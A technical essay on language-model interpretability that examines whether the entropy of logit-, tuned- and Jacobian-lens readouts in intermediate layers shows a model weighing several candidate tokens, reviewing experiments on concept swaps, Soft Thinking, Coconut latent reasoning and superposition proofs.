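In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They decoded the vector at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". "Arithmetic" and "math" ranked high in the earlier layers, followed by "nine" and then "seven". The readout switched to "edly", which completes the word, only in the last few layers. The sentence being copied almost entirely determines the next token, so the words in the middle layers can't be alternatives to "edly".

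In another, the model had to count the characters in each line of a passage as it read. At the end of a 40-character line, the readout moved from "lines", "sentence" and "length" to "forty", and also contained 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". These numbers may be candidates for the length of the line, but not for the next token, which was the start of the next line. Or they may appear together just because the vectors for nearby numbers are similar.

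Several numbers in one readout can be steps in a single calculation rather than competing answers. When Claude Opus 4.5 read "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 climbed the rankings together, then reached the top one after another in the order the calculation requires. A researcher who looked only at the spread in the earlier layers might wrongly conclude that the model was undecided between three answers.

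To test whether the model uses these concepts, the researchers swapped them. They measured how strongly a vector points along the lens vectors of two tokens, exchanged the two values, left everything else unchanged and ran the remaining layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer about legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap made the corresponding new answer the most probable output 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

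The "spider" swap took effect in earlier layers than a swap of the answers themselves, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth. This suggests that the "spider" swap does not change the answer directly through a trace of "8" in the "spider" vector. If it did, the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also replaced one concept with another, such as France with China, in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and did the same with months, animals and numbers. Only 76 of the 192 swaps produced the expected answer at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps failed most often where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly, and those involving number words did especially badly.

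A decoded concept may also play no part in the current prediction. In one example, the model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The same swap had no effect when the task was to continue the passage. The model still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have represented the language in some other form for that task.

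The decoded words can also omit information that affects the next token, just as they can include concepts that don't affect it. When the model continued a text with lines of even length, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet the readout contained almost no number words, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the task was to state the length of a line, numbers did appear in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

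The share of positions where the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token near the top was close to zero in the early layers, rose slowly through the middle and jumped in the last few. A fall in entropy in those last layers may therefore reflect a change in what the decoded words stand for, rather than a choice among the words decoded in earlier layers. In the copying experiment, "edly" replaced "nine" and "seven" because the readout switched from the silent calculation to the output, not because the model chose among the three.

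This caution also applies to the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the later middle layers, its readouts converge on those of the Jacobian lens and share much of their content. Part of the late drop in logit lens entropy could therefore come from a change in what the readout shows rather than from the model eliminating alternatives.

### Evidence for real alternatives

Some decoded words seem to be candidates for the output. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and decoded the vector just before the name. "Soccer" ranked high, and the model answered "Soccer". Across 14 categories, including sports, languages and countries, they ranked ten possible answers by their scores in the lens and in the output. The two rankings were highly correlated, and more so in later layers.

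Here the next token is the answer, so the same word can be both a concept in use and a real alternative. The correlation suggests that the middle layers already contain a ranking of possible answers, as the breadth reading implies. But it could also arise because "soccer" is a more common word and a more typical sport than "lacrosse", so any two reasonable rankings of sports would tend to agree. Comparing the lens order in one conversation with the output order in another, where the model names a different sport, would show how much of the correlation is specific to the model's choice.

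The swaps provide causal evidence. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". In the larger test, the researchers chose replacements at random from answers outside the model's top ten, and the swap moved 88 percent of them into the top five.

They then tested whether this effect is specific to the lens vectors. Without using the lens, they derived a vector for each concept from the model's activations on prompts such as "Tell me about rugby". They split each vector into a part that a combination of 16 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping along it brought the new answer into the top five in 59 percent of trials. Swapping along the remainder at the same strength did so in 5 percent. The 59 percent is better compared with this 5 percent than with the 88 percent, which came from swapping pure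 lens vectors rather than part of a concept vector.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the method selects lens vectors for their effect on what the model writes. The same split is more informative for two-step questions, where the swapped concept differs from the word that the model outputs. On these questions, swapping the lens part changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28 percent. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from altering the lens part in later layers, the remainder's rate fell to 6 percent.

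Neither experiment shows that several answers were available before the intervention. Swapping in "Rugby" shows that the later layers will use a "Rugby" vector if one is present, but the experimenter put it there. One could test whether other sports were already available by removing "Soccer" without adding anything and checking whether the model then names the sport that ranked second in the lens. If it did so reliably, and the lens ranking predicted the answer better than measures of how common or typical the sports are, the second-ranked sport would be a real alternative.

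Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tasks using the tuned lens. In the first half of Pythia-6.9B's layers, the permitted answers rose to the top of the ranking, so on questions with four options, A, B, C and D became the four highest-ranked tokens. In the second half, their order kept changing. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer. The permitted answers are clearly relevant to the next word, and the effective number among them is at most four. But a vector that encoded only "an option letter comes next" would also bring all four letters to the top, just as a vector that encoded only "a name comes next" would favour many names in the umbrella example.

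### Entropy over concepts in use

The model writes exactly one token at each position, so the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. If "Anna" has a probability of 0.9, all other tokens together have 0.1. But a vector can encode several concepts at once, such as "arithmetic", "nine" and "painting", and encoding one need not weaken the others.

Softmax nevertheless makes their shares add up to 1. Suppose one concept has a logit far above every other token. Its share is close to 1, and so is the effective number. If nine more concepts reach the same logit, each has a share of about 0.1, and the effective number rises to 10. The first concept is as strong as before, and the model is no less certain of anything. It now represents nine more concepts, so higher entropy may even mean that it has extracted more information from the passage.

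To see how much this can distort a count of next words, let w be the share of probability on tokens that could come next. The entropy then splits into three parts:

H = H_b(w) + w H_next + (1 − w) H_other

H_b(w) is the entropy of the two-way split between tokens that could come next and all other tokens. H_next is the entropy among the tokens that could come next, and H_other is the entropy among the rest. Suppose a readout at "ook" gave "edly" a probability of 0.2 and ten concepts 0.08 each. H_next would be zero because only "edly" could come next. The split would contribute 0.50 nats and the concepts 1.84, for a total of 2.34 nats and an effective number of 10.4, but none of this entropy would concern the choice of the next token.

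Researchers who use entropy as evidence of breadth should therefore report w and H_next separately. To do this, they need a list of the tokens that could come next, and they can get only a rough one from the final distribution. Tan and colleagues measured how much probability earlier layers give to the top tokens in the final distribution, which is one estimate of w. It was close to zero in early layers.

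Related words also complicate the count. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and recorded which ones appeared among the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens at each comma, in any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far appeared, with only one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not yet read. The animals largely disappeared after a single colour word.

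They conclude that the model represents the category "animal" through the words that belong to it. If so, a single concept can fill a readout with dozens of tokens and give it a high effective number. But each readout was taken at a comma in a list of animals, where another animal was due, so the unread animals may have been real alternatives for the next word. Decoding at a position where no animal could come next, such as the middle of a verb, would help distinguish these explanations.

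The same study counts active concepts without using entropy. For each vector, the researchers added lens vectors one at a time and stopped when the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median count was about 25. This method avoids the problems of logit scale and the softmax total, but it counts any concept the lens can name, so a count of 25 does not mean 25 candidates for the next word. The chosen lens vectors also explained at most 10 percent more of the variance than random directions did, so the count leaves out most of what a layer represents.

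### Default guesses and noise

In early layers, readouts are often very common words. Gupta and colleagues found this with the tuned lens and call it guessing. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens dominated the first layer's readouts but made up only 33 percent of final predictions. The researchers argue that when a layer has little information about the context, predicting from word frequencies works best, and that pretraining naturally leads to this strategy.

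The problem with this explanation is that pretraining scores only the final output, so it does not reward the first layer for ranking "the" above "umbrella". The tuned lens's training loss, however, falls when the lens returns common words in the absence of better information, so the guess may come from the lens rather than the model.

Gurnee and colleagues report evidence for this in Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity, and removing the lens's constant term, b_ℓ, made its readouts nearly the same as those of the logit lens. Its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came from the constant alone, which is the same for every passage. But Gupta and colleagues found that "the" remained common even when it had little weight in training the lens, which makes it harder to attribute everything to the lens. It would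 be easy to remove b_ℓ in their models too and count the common words again.

The logit lens can have a built-in preference of its own. If ĥ is the standardised vector, and g and c are LayerNorm's learned weights and offset, the logits are

W_U norm(h) = W_U (g ⊙ ĥ) + W_U c

where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The last term does not depend on the passage or the layer. An independent experimenter who tested the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 Small found a correlation of 0.66 between this fixed term and the logarithm of token frequency. After subtracting it, the typical rank of the model's final prediction in the first-layer logit lens fell from 43 to 910. Much of the apparent foresight at that layer was simply a preference for common words. RMSNorm has no offset, so this mechanism can't explain common words in Llama models.

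Default guesses also affect claims about when a model has computed the next word. Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the tuned lens's top guess at around layer 5 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. But a lens that returns "the" by default will match the final prediction early whenever that prediction is "the". To show that an early layer has computed the word, one would have to check that the lens gives "the" a higher probability at that layer when it is the final prediction than when it is not.

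Pure noise is harder to recognise from entropy, because random logits can produce almost any entropy, depending on their scale. Gurnee and colleagues use a better indicator, the excess kurtosis of the logits, which measures how far a few extreme values stand out compared with a normal distribution, whose excess kurtosis is zero. Unlike entropy, it doesn't change when every logit is doubled. In about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens's logits had an excess kurtosis near zero, so they looked much like random draws. The kurtosis then began to rise. The researchers can't tell whether the early layers contain nothing that can be expressed in words or the lens fails to read them. Either way, the entropy of those readouts is not evidence of candidate words.

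### Tests on other models

The experimenter who studied the offset in GPT-2 was trying to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens, and failed. The comparison measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium, and at the remaining layer the Jacobian lens led by one rank (220 versus 221). The Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, by roughly 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 Small.

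The implementation seems sound. With the identity matrix in place of J_ℓ, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched those obtained by perturbing the network. The first fit used only 30 texts, but fitting on 150 made little difference. Leaving out the first positions of each text, where GPT-2's vectors can be extremely long, improved the early ranks by a factor of about 20, but the Jacobian lens still did worse.

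The failure to predict the next token is consistent with the original paper, where the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at matching the output. The result for later tokens is harder to explain, because the lens is designed to include effects on later positions. Still, a concept can be useful without appearing in the next five tokens, and a gap in nats may partly reflect badly scaled logits. The experiment did not test whether the lens finds intermediate concepts, which is the main claim made for it. GPT-2 is also one of the models where the logit lens works best, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether small models have the same kind of concept representations as the large ones they studied.

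Results were more favourable on a larger open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. An interpretability researcher whom Anthropic had asked for a public review fitted the lens to this model using 25 texts and reproduced several of the findings. The researcher considers the evidence from two-step questions strong, but notes that on some prompts in Qwen, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. They recommend using the lens to form hypotheses, but are more doubtful about using it to confirm them. In the researcher's view, the lens outperformed the logit lens in the paper's tests mostly because it includes later positions, and so shows words that are not about to come next.

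Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence". In a preliminary finding from the review, these tokens appeared in the lens after ambiguous text, such as a line of verse that could have been prose, and were followed by words such as "song" or "poem". Weakening the corresponding vectors made the model worse at identifying the kind of text. So a readout can have low entropy even when the model has not settled on an interpretation of the passage. For example, if a readout gave one of these phrases a probability of 0.95, its effective number of candidates would be close to 1.

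### English words in other languages

Researchers have known since at least 2024 that decoded words can differ from output words. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reported English words decoded from the intermediate layers of multilingual models that were processing other languages. An English word decoded partway through a Chinese sentence is rarely a candidate for the next token. It more plausibly stands for a meaning that the model will express in Chinese.

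Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and it answered with the Chinese word for "big". In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens gave that word, the English words "big" and "bigger", and the word "Chinese". When they replaced "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer", the answer changed to the Chinese word for "long". The model had only one answer, but a readout that divided its probability evenly among the four tokens would have an effective number of 4.

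This does not establish that the model works in English. According to the public review, words with the same meaning in two languages probably have similar vectors in the unembedding matrix. English vectors may also be longer, which would spread their logits more widely and bring more English words to the top of the ranking. The layer might then encode a meaning that belongs to neither language, and the English would come from the readout. The swap doesn't rule this out, because changing the English vector would also change whatever it shares with the Chinese one.

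### When the final candidates appear

If the intermediate layers hold real alternatives, the words that end up near the top of the output should appear in those layers too. For facts, they often appear late. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the model answered correctly and recorded the layer at which the answer first became the tuned lens's top prediction. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, this happened at around layer 15 for one-token answers. For three-token answers, such as "New York City", it happened at around layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. "City" is easy to predict once the model has written "New York", but the first token, which is the most important choice, becomes the top prediction only near the last layer.

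In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT2-XL and recorded the layer at which the token at each rank stopped changing. The top-ranked token tended to settle first, then the second, and so on down to the fifth. They propose that the model works through a series of tasks, determining the token at each rank in turn.

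But they found nearly the same order, down to the fourth rank, in a copy of GPT2-XL with random weights. An untrained model has no sensible candidates, so the order alone can't show that a model is choosing between words. Simple statistics may explain the order. Among many random numbers with a roughly normal or exponential upper tail, the expected gap between the k-th largest and the next is about proportional to 1/k. So the gap below the top token is about twice the gap below the second and three times the gap below the third. Smaller gaps are easier to reverse as layers add to the logits, so the lower ranks keep changing for longer.

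They interpret the result of their intervention as a signal to move on to the next rank. It also has a simpler explanation. They took two positions with the same final prediction, one where it settled early and one where it settled late, and moved the vector from the early position into the late one. If the vector came from a layer where the prediction had already settled, the prediction usually settled at once in the late position. The transplanted vector already ranked the shared prediction first, so moving it also moved the answer.

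Lioubashevski and colleagues have better evidence that some runners-up are real alternatives. They selected positions where the model's top token was wrong and checked how often the second was right. The second token was right 31.99 percent of the time when it had settled at least seven layers before the output, compared with 17.14 percent when the last layer determined it. Runners-up that settle early are therefore more likely to be sensible continuations. However, the two groups come from different positions in the text, and some of the difference may be because the early group contains easier words.

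The timing limits how far these results support the inference that high entropy means the model is considering more candidate words. Hu combines them with measurements on newer models and suggests that the distribution first concentrates, then the top token settles, and then the runners-up do. If that is the usual order, entropy is already well below its peak by the time the final alternatives are in place. The layers with the highest entropy would then mostly show other words, whether concepts, default guesses or noise.

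## Tests in which the number of candidates is known

In ordinary text, nobody knows how many words a layer represents as possible continuations, so we cannot check entropy against the true number. An experimenter can solve this problem by fixing the number in advance. If entropy reflects the number of candidates, a layer should have higher entropy when the model receives ten alternatives than when it receives one. If the entropy is the same in both cases, or just as high in a network that has no candidates, it measures something else.

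Two methods that let a model reason without writing words make such tests possible. Normally a model works through a problem by writing out its steps, a chain of thought. It picks one token at a time, and that token's embedding (its vector in the input lookup table) becomes the next input. Soft Thinking, a decoding method from 2025 that needs no training, instead feeds back a weighted average of embeddings,

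ẽ = Σ α_i e_i

where e_i is the embedding of token i, and the weights α_i are the model's own probabilities for its top tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips the probabilities and feeds the final-layer vector itself back as the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. With Soft Thinking, an experimenter can set the weights by hand and so decide how many tokens go in. With Coconut, a suitable task fixes the number of alternatives at each step.

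### Mixed words as input

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested both methods. They first ran Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B, which has 64 layers, with problems from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics questions. At every fiftieth step they applied the logit lens at five layers, both during Soft Thinking and while the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. The two entropy profiles were nearly identical, and both fell to almost zero at the last layer. A model that kept considering several words should have had higher entropy with the mixed inputs, so they conclude that it reduces each mix to a single word within the first few layers.

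The two runs produced different texts, which could have hidden a difference, so the researchers also changed one input at a time, replacing a mix with the embedding of its most heavily weighted token. The vectors with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. The KL divergence between the decoded distributions was about 0.0001 in the middle layers.

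Neither result is strong evidence, because the mixes were almost single tokens to begin with. The weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, which is what two tokens with weights of about 96 and 4 percent would give. If the two embeddings are equally long and at right angles, such a mix already has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with its main component before the first layer has run. The possible effect on entropy is small too. Suppose the model processed every token in the mix separately, in proportion to its weight. The decoded distribution would then be the weighted average of the distributions p_i that the tokens produce on their own, and its entropy would obey

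H(Σ α_i p_i) ≤ Σ α_i H(p_i) + H(α)

Even perfect parallel processing could therefore add only 0.18 nats on average, which would be hard to see in a profile averaged over many steps.

In a follow-up, the researchers removed this objection by giving the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight, which raises the possible increase in entropy to as much as ln 15, or 2.7 nats. The entropy profiles still looked like those of an ordinary chain of thought, both in QwQ-32B and in the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B, and the middle-layer vectors were close to those that the top token alone would produce. The weights no longer favoured that token, so presumably the preceding text did. Entropy therefore failed as a count of candidates in this test, since it did not rise with the number of words at the input, which went from 1 to 15.

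But the words in the mix are alternatives for the current position, while the readout is a distribution over tokens for the next position. Many of the mixes combined punctuation marks or brackets, and "(" and "{" may well lead to the same next token. If they do, the distributions p_i would be the same, and the entropy would not rise even if the model kept the two brackets separate. A better test uses tokens that lead to different continuations.

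In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for steps where QwQ-32B's two most probable tokens led to very different predictions, and mixed those two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They also ran the model with each token alone. At every layer, they counted how many of the top words from each single-token run were among the top ten words of the mixed run. The overlap with both runs rose over the first two or three layers. After that, the overlap with the first token's run climbed to 100 percent and the overlap with the second's declined.

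Wu and colleagues describe this as considering both paths and then pruning one. The claim that the model considers both is doubtful, because after two layers the vector still consists largely of the mixed input, and a readout will find traces of both tokens whether or not the model uses them. The claim that it prunes one is better supported, though the first token had the larger weight and was also the token the model tended to choose. Reversing the weights would separate these two effects.

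These results also limit how much of the high entropy in the middle layers could come from a choice between two tokens. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67 nats, so considering both tokens could add at most that much. Any further entropy in those layers would also be present if the model were considering only one token.

### Random words and random weights

In a cleaner version of the test, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues drew k tokens at random from the vocabulary, so the choice did not depend on the model. They gave each token a weight of 1/k and fed the mix to Pythia-1B. Entropy fell steeply in the trained model's last layers whatever the value of k, but stayed near its maximum in the untrained copy. When they repeated the test on versions of the model saved during pretraining, the final-layer entropy began near the maximum and declined gradually as training continued.

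They infer that pretraining teaches a model to commit to one token in its last layers. The untrained copy has high entropy even though it has no candidates. A study that treats high entropy as a sign that a model is considering many words should therefore first show that entropy is lower in an untrained copy of the same model.

The inference about commitment is uncertain, because training also changes the scale of the logits. A network's initial weights are small, so its logits are nearly equal for any input. As the weights grow during training, the logits spread out and the entropy falls. This would happen to some extent even if the network never learned to choose between words. Rescaling the random network's logits to have the same variance as the trained model's would show how much of the difference is due to scale.

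The trained model's final entropy is low even though no word is an obvious continuation of ten random words blended together. The model therefore can't have reached its confident output by weighing ten sensible options and picking the best. It seems more likely that the last layers produce a confident distribution from nearly any input. If so, the late fall in entropy on ordinary text is also only weak evidence that the model has been choosing among candidates.

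All of these tests insert alternatives from outside. They show that a pretrained model makes little use of blends that were absent from its training, but a model that reads an ordinary word might still develop several continuations internally. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is a reason to look at models that have learned to use such blends.

### Coconut on graph puzzles

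Hao and colleagues built a set of puzzles called ProsQA, which state relationships between invented categories. A small puzzle might state that every borp is a lemp, every borp is a zell, every lemp is a crin, and Sam is a borp, then ask whether Sam is a crin or a dolt. The categories form a graph, and the solver has to find a path from "borp" to one of the two options. There are two candidates one step from "borp", "lemp" and "zell", and only "lemp" leads to the answer. An experimenter therefore knows how many candidates there are at each depth and which tokens they are.

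Coconut's training begins with ordinary written solutions. Each later stage replaces one more written step, working from the start of the solution, with a latent step, which is a position whose input is the previous position's final-layer vector. The loss covers only the remaining words and the answer, so training doesn't specify what a latent step should contain. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 this way and made it switch back to words after different numbers of latent steps. They concluded from the probabilities it then gave to the categories that a latent step can encode several possible next steps at once. On this interpretation, the model performs a breadth-first search, examining all categories one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on.

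Accuracy also rose with the number of latent steps. However, a model with fewer latent steps had to write out the rest of the solution in words, where it could invent a relationship or follow a path to the wrong category. The comparison therefore shows that latent steps are better than written ones on these puzzles, but not that they are better than no steps at all.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this by deleting the latent steps. They did so in four pretrained models that they had fine-tuned with Coconut, and in small GPT-2-style models that they had trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles with a 40-token vocabulary:

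| Model | Accuracy with latent steps | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100% | 100% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 4 layers, from scratch | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| 8 layers, from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

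The fine-tuned models hardly needed the latent steps. When the researchers decoded those steps in GPT-2 and compared the probabilities of the categories, the final answer dominated from the first step. In a model trained to write its solutions, the correct next category led in the early steps, and the answer overtook it only at the end. The Coconut model had apparently learned to find the answer while reading the question and then retain it through the latent steps. There may be exceptions, since 17 of 500 test questions were answered correctly only with the latent steps.

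In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why the same kind of model looked like a breadth-first search to its inventors. They trained a version of GPT-2 on the same staged curriculum but used fixed, learned tokens where Coconut feeds back its vectors. Its decoded probabilities followed the same pattern as Coconut's, with entropy falling and the probability of the correct categories rising from step to step. When they kept the feedback but disturbed the curriculum by mixing in other stages, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore depends on the curriculum and can appear without the mechanism that was supposed to produce it. Most of the probability was also on categories that lead to the answer, whereas a parallel search would have to keep some wrong ones as well.

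### Breadth in models trained from scratch

The small models trained from scratch behaved differently. At intermediate steps, the two-layer model gave the correct next category the largest share of probability and most of the rest to the other categories the graph allowed at that point. In the example, "lemp" would lead and "zell" would have a substantial share. This is better evidence of breadth than any entropy figure, because it shows that the probability is shared among tokens the puzzle makes available.

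Without latent steps, the score drops from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. Guessing between the two options would score 50 percent, so the model must usually have named something that was not an option. It may have answered for the wrong depth, because these models learned in training to name the first category on the path after one latent step, the second after two, and so on. For the fine-tuned models, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two options, which rules out such answers. Scoring the small models the same way would make the two halves of the table comparable.

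The size of the drop also varies with the model's depth and width. Over three training runs, accuracy in the two-layer models fell from 96.0 to 30.9 percent on average without latent steps. The eight-layer models lost only 15 percentage points on average and the twelve-layer models 17, with large differences between runs. In the deeper models, the final answer also appeared early in the readout. Extra layers thus seem to let a model find the answer without its latent steps, as the fine-tuned models do. Among two-layer models, the wider ones lost more. Those with 64-dimensional vectors scored about 65 percent and lost less than 3 points without latent steps, while those with 768 dimensions scored about 97 percent and lost 65 points.

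Removing part of a model's computation can also do harm for reasons unrelated to its content. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to play chess with latent steps and then altered the vectors in those steps. Replacing the vectors with random noise of the same size, or with one fixed vector for every position on the board, had no measurable effect on how often the model chose a legal move. Deleting them reduced legal moves slightly. Replacing them with zeros reduced legal moves from 48 to 1 percent before reinforcement learning, and from 61 to 9 percent after it. The model made no visible use of what the vectors contained, but its performance collapsed with zeros because they were unlike any input in its training.

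A stronger test of the two-layer model would therefore substitute latent steps from a different puzzle, which have the right form but the wrong content. Even that would not show that the model uses the alternatives. Early in a puzzle, the model may be unable to determine which neighbour leads to the answer, in which case dividing its probability among them minimises its training loss. The spread would then reflect uncertainty about the next category, but the following step might build only on the most probable one. An experimenter could test this by removing only the part of the vector that encodes "zell" and checking whether the categories beyond "zell" disappear from the next step.

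The logit lens entropy at these positions partly agrees with the other evidence. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, where one answer dominated, latent steps had almost no entropy at any layer. In the two-layer model, they had more entropy than written steps did. But written steps in the fine-tuned GPT-2 also had high entropy until about layer 8 or 9, although the model was following a single path there. Judged by entropy alone, those written steps would seem to involve a wider search than the latent steps. The low entropy of the latent steps may also be due to the format of their input. That input is already a final-layer vector, which is what the unembedding matrix was fitted to, so the readout can have low entropy from the first layer on.

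The identity of the tokens and the effect of removal are therefore more informative than entropy, and they are most useful together. Aswal and colleagues found that deleting the latent steps cut their Coconut model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.7 to 7.7 percent, even though few of those steps decoded to more than one intermediate result. A large drop in accuracy does not by itself show that the steps held many alternatives.

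### A proof that one vector can hold many candidates

The strongest theoretical case for superposition comes from Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025). In *Reasoning by Superposition*, they prove that a transformer with two layers can decide which of two nodes in a graph is reachable from a starting node, using as many latent steps as the longest of the shortest paths between nodes. The best known result for written steps needs a number that grows with the square of the number of nodes. After c latent steps in their construction, the vector is

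t_c = (1/√n) Σ u_v

where the sum runs over the n nodes that are reachable within c steps, and u_v is the embedding of node v. The embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so no node interferes with the rest.

The first layer copies both ends of each connection in the graph to one position. In the second layer, the latent step attends to every connection that starts at a node it already contains, and adds the node at the other end. A feed-forward block then removes weak traces of other nodes and makes the weights equal again. At the end, the model compares the two options and picks the one present in the vector.

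This vector is also an ideal test for entropy, because it contains exactly n candidates and nothing else. If we decode it with the same embeddings, each reachable node has a logit of 1/√n and every other token has a logit of 0. With a vocabulary of 40 tokens, the effective number of candidates depends on the scale by which we multiply those logits:

| Scale | Effective number, one reachable node | Effective number, four reachable nodes |
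|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.1 | 39.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

At the original scale, the entropy of the readout corresponds to about 40 candidates, whether there is really one or four. At a scale of 20, it gives the right number in both cases. The four reachable nodes rank above all other tokens at every scale, so the ranking reveals the superposition without any adjustment. Even though the superposition here is perfect by construction, the entropy gives the correct number only if someone has chosen the right scale.

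Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles, and it learned something close to the construction. Its latent steps were more similar to the embeddings of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones, and most similar to those of nodes at exactly the current depth. The second layer's attention followed the same order. They also trained a version whose target at each stage was a random node at the right depth instead of the node on the correct path. Both versions developed similar representations and reached near-perfect accuracy. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) continues this work by analysing how such vectors arise during training.

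This study does not rely on entropy, and the unreachable nodes serve as a built-in control, since a vector with no information about the graph would be equally similar to both groups. To test whether the latent steps matter, it compares the model with others trained to write out their steps or to answer at once, which solved about 75 percent of the puzzles. The comparison shows that training with latent steps helps, but not whether the finished model depends on them. The deletion experiments of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues on similar two-layer models partly address that question. Together, the two studies are good evidence that superposition occurs in small, wide models trained on a task that rewards it, but they are not evidence that it occurs in ordinary pretrained models.

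### Trained superposition in larger models

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025) claim to have taught superposition to pretrained models as well, in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (first titled *Latent Reasoning in LLMs as a Vocabulary-Space Superposition*). Their method compresses written solutions to mathematics problems into latent tokens, then trains the model to produce those tokens. Each latent token is a weighted average of embeddings, as in Soft Thinking, but represents two or four written tokens. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the two-token version averaged 55.8 percent on four sets of fairly easy problems. A model that wrote out its solutions scored 53.8 percent and needed more than five times as many steps.

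High entropy is partly built into this design. A latent token that replaces "16 − 3" has to give probability to "16", "−" and "3", which are successive parts of one calculation and not rival answers. Deng and colleagues measured this compression separately and confirmed that a typical latent token covers more than one token of the same solution. To look for rival solutions, they had GPT-5 write alternative ones for each problem and measured how much probability the latent tokens gave to the tokens of each. For solution m,

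score_m = average over steps of ln(probability on the tokens of solution m at that step)

A softmax over the scores gives each solution a share, and the exponential of the entropy of those shares is the effective number of solutions. This number averaged between 3 and 4, well above the paper's threshold of 1.7 for parallel reasoning.

The formula makes a high value easy to reach. Suppose there are two solutions, and the first receives 7/3 times as much probability as the second at each of six steps. Because the score is an average, the shares are 70 and 30 percent and the effective number is 1.84, which counts as parallel. If the score accumulated the evidence over the six steps instead of averaging it, the odds would be about 161 to 1 and the effective number 1.04. A readout that carried no information and gave the tokens of every solution the same probability would produce the highest possible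 value, which is the number of solutions on the list.

The solutions also overlap. Two versions of the same sum share most of their numbers and symbols, and the researchers discarded an alternative only if it was at least 90 percent similar to another. To allow for solutions that begin the same way, they set the threshold at 1.7 instead of 1, but they justified this value by argument rather than measurement. A proper baseline would be the same measure computed for a model that writes out a single solution. The researchers also removed parts of the training procedure, which lowered accuracy, but they never removed the latent tokens from the finished model. The method clearly works, but they have not tested whether it works by following several solutions at once.

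*Lapras* relies on entropy more directly. It trains language models to answer questions about sensor recordings, such as heart signals, using six latent steps instead of a written explanation. In one example, decoding the latent steps through the model's output matrix gave an effective number of about 22 tokens, whereas the readout was sharp at nearly all 140 steps of a written explanation. The paper interprets this as a sign that each latent step keeps several continuations open.

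But the two kinds of step had different training. At each written step, the model learned to predict one particular token through the output matrix. A latent step passes its vector to the next step through a separate learned projection, and the training compares the model's internal vectors with those of a teacher model only at the first token of the answer. Nothing in this training requires a latent step's vector to be readable through the output matrix, so a mismatch between the two would also produce a flat distribution. The paper reports no control for this, such as applying the same readout to a model that has latent steps but has not learned to use them.

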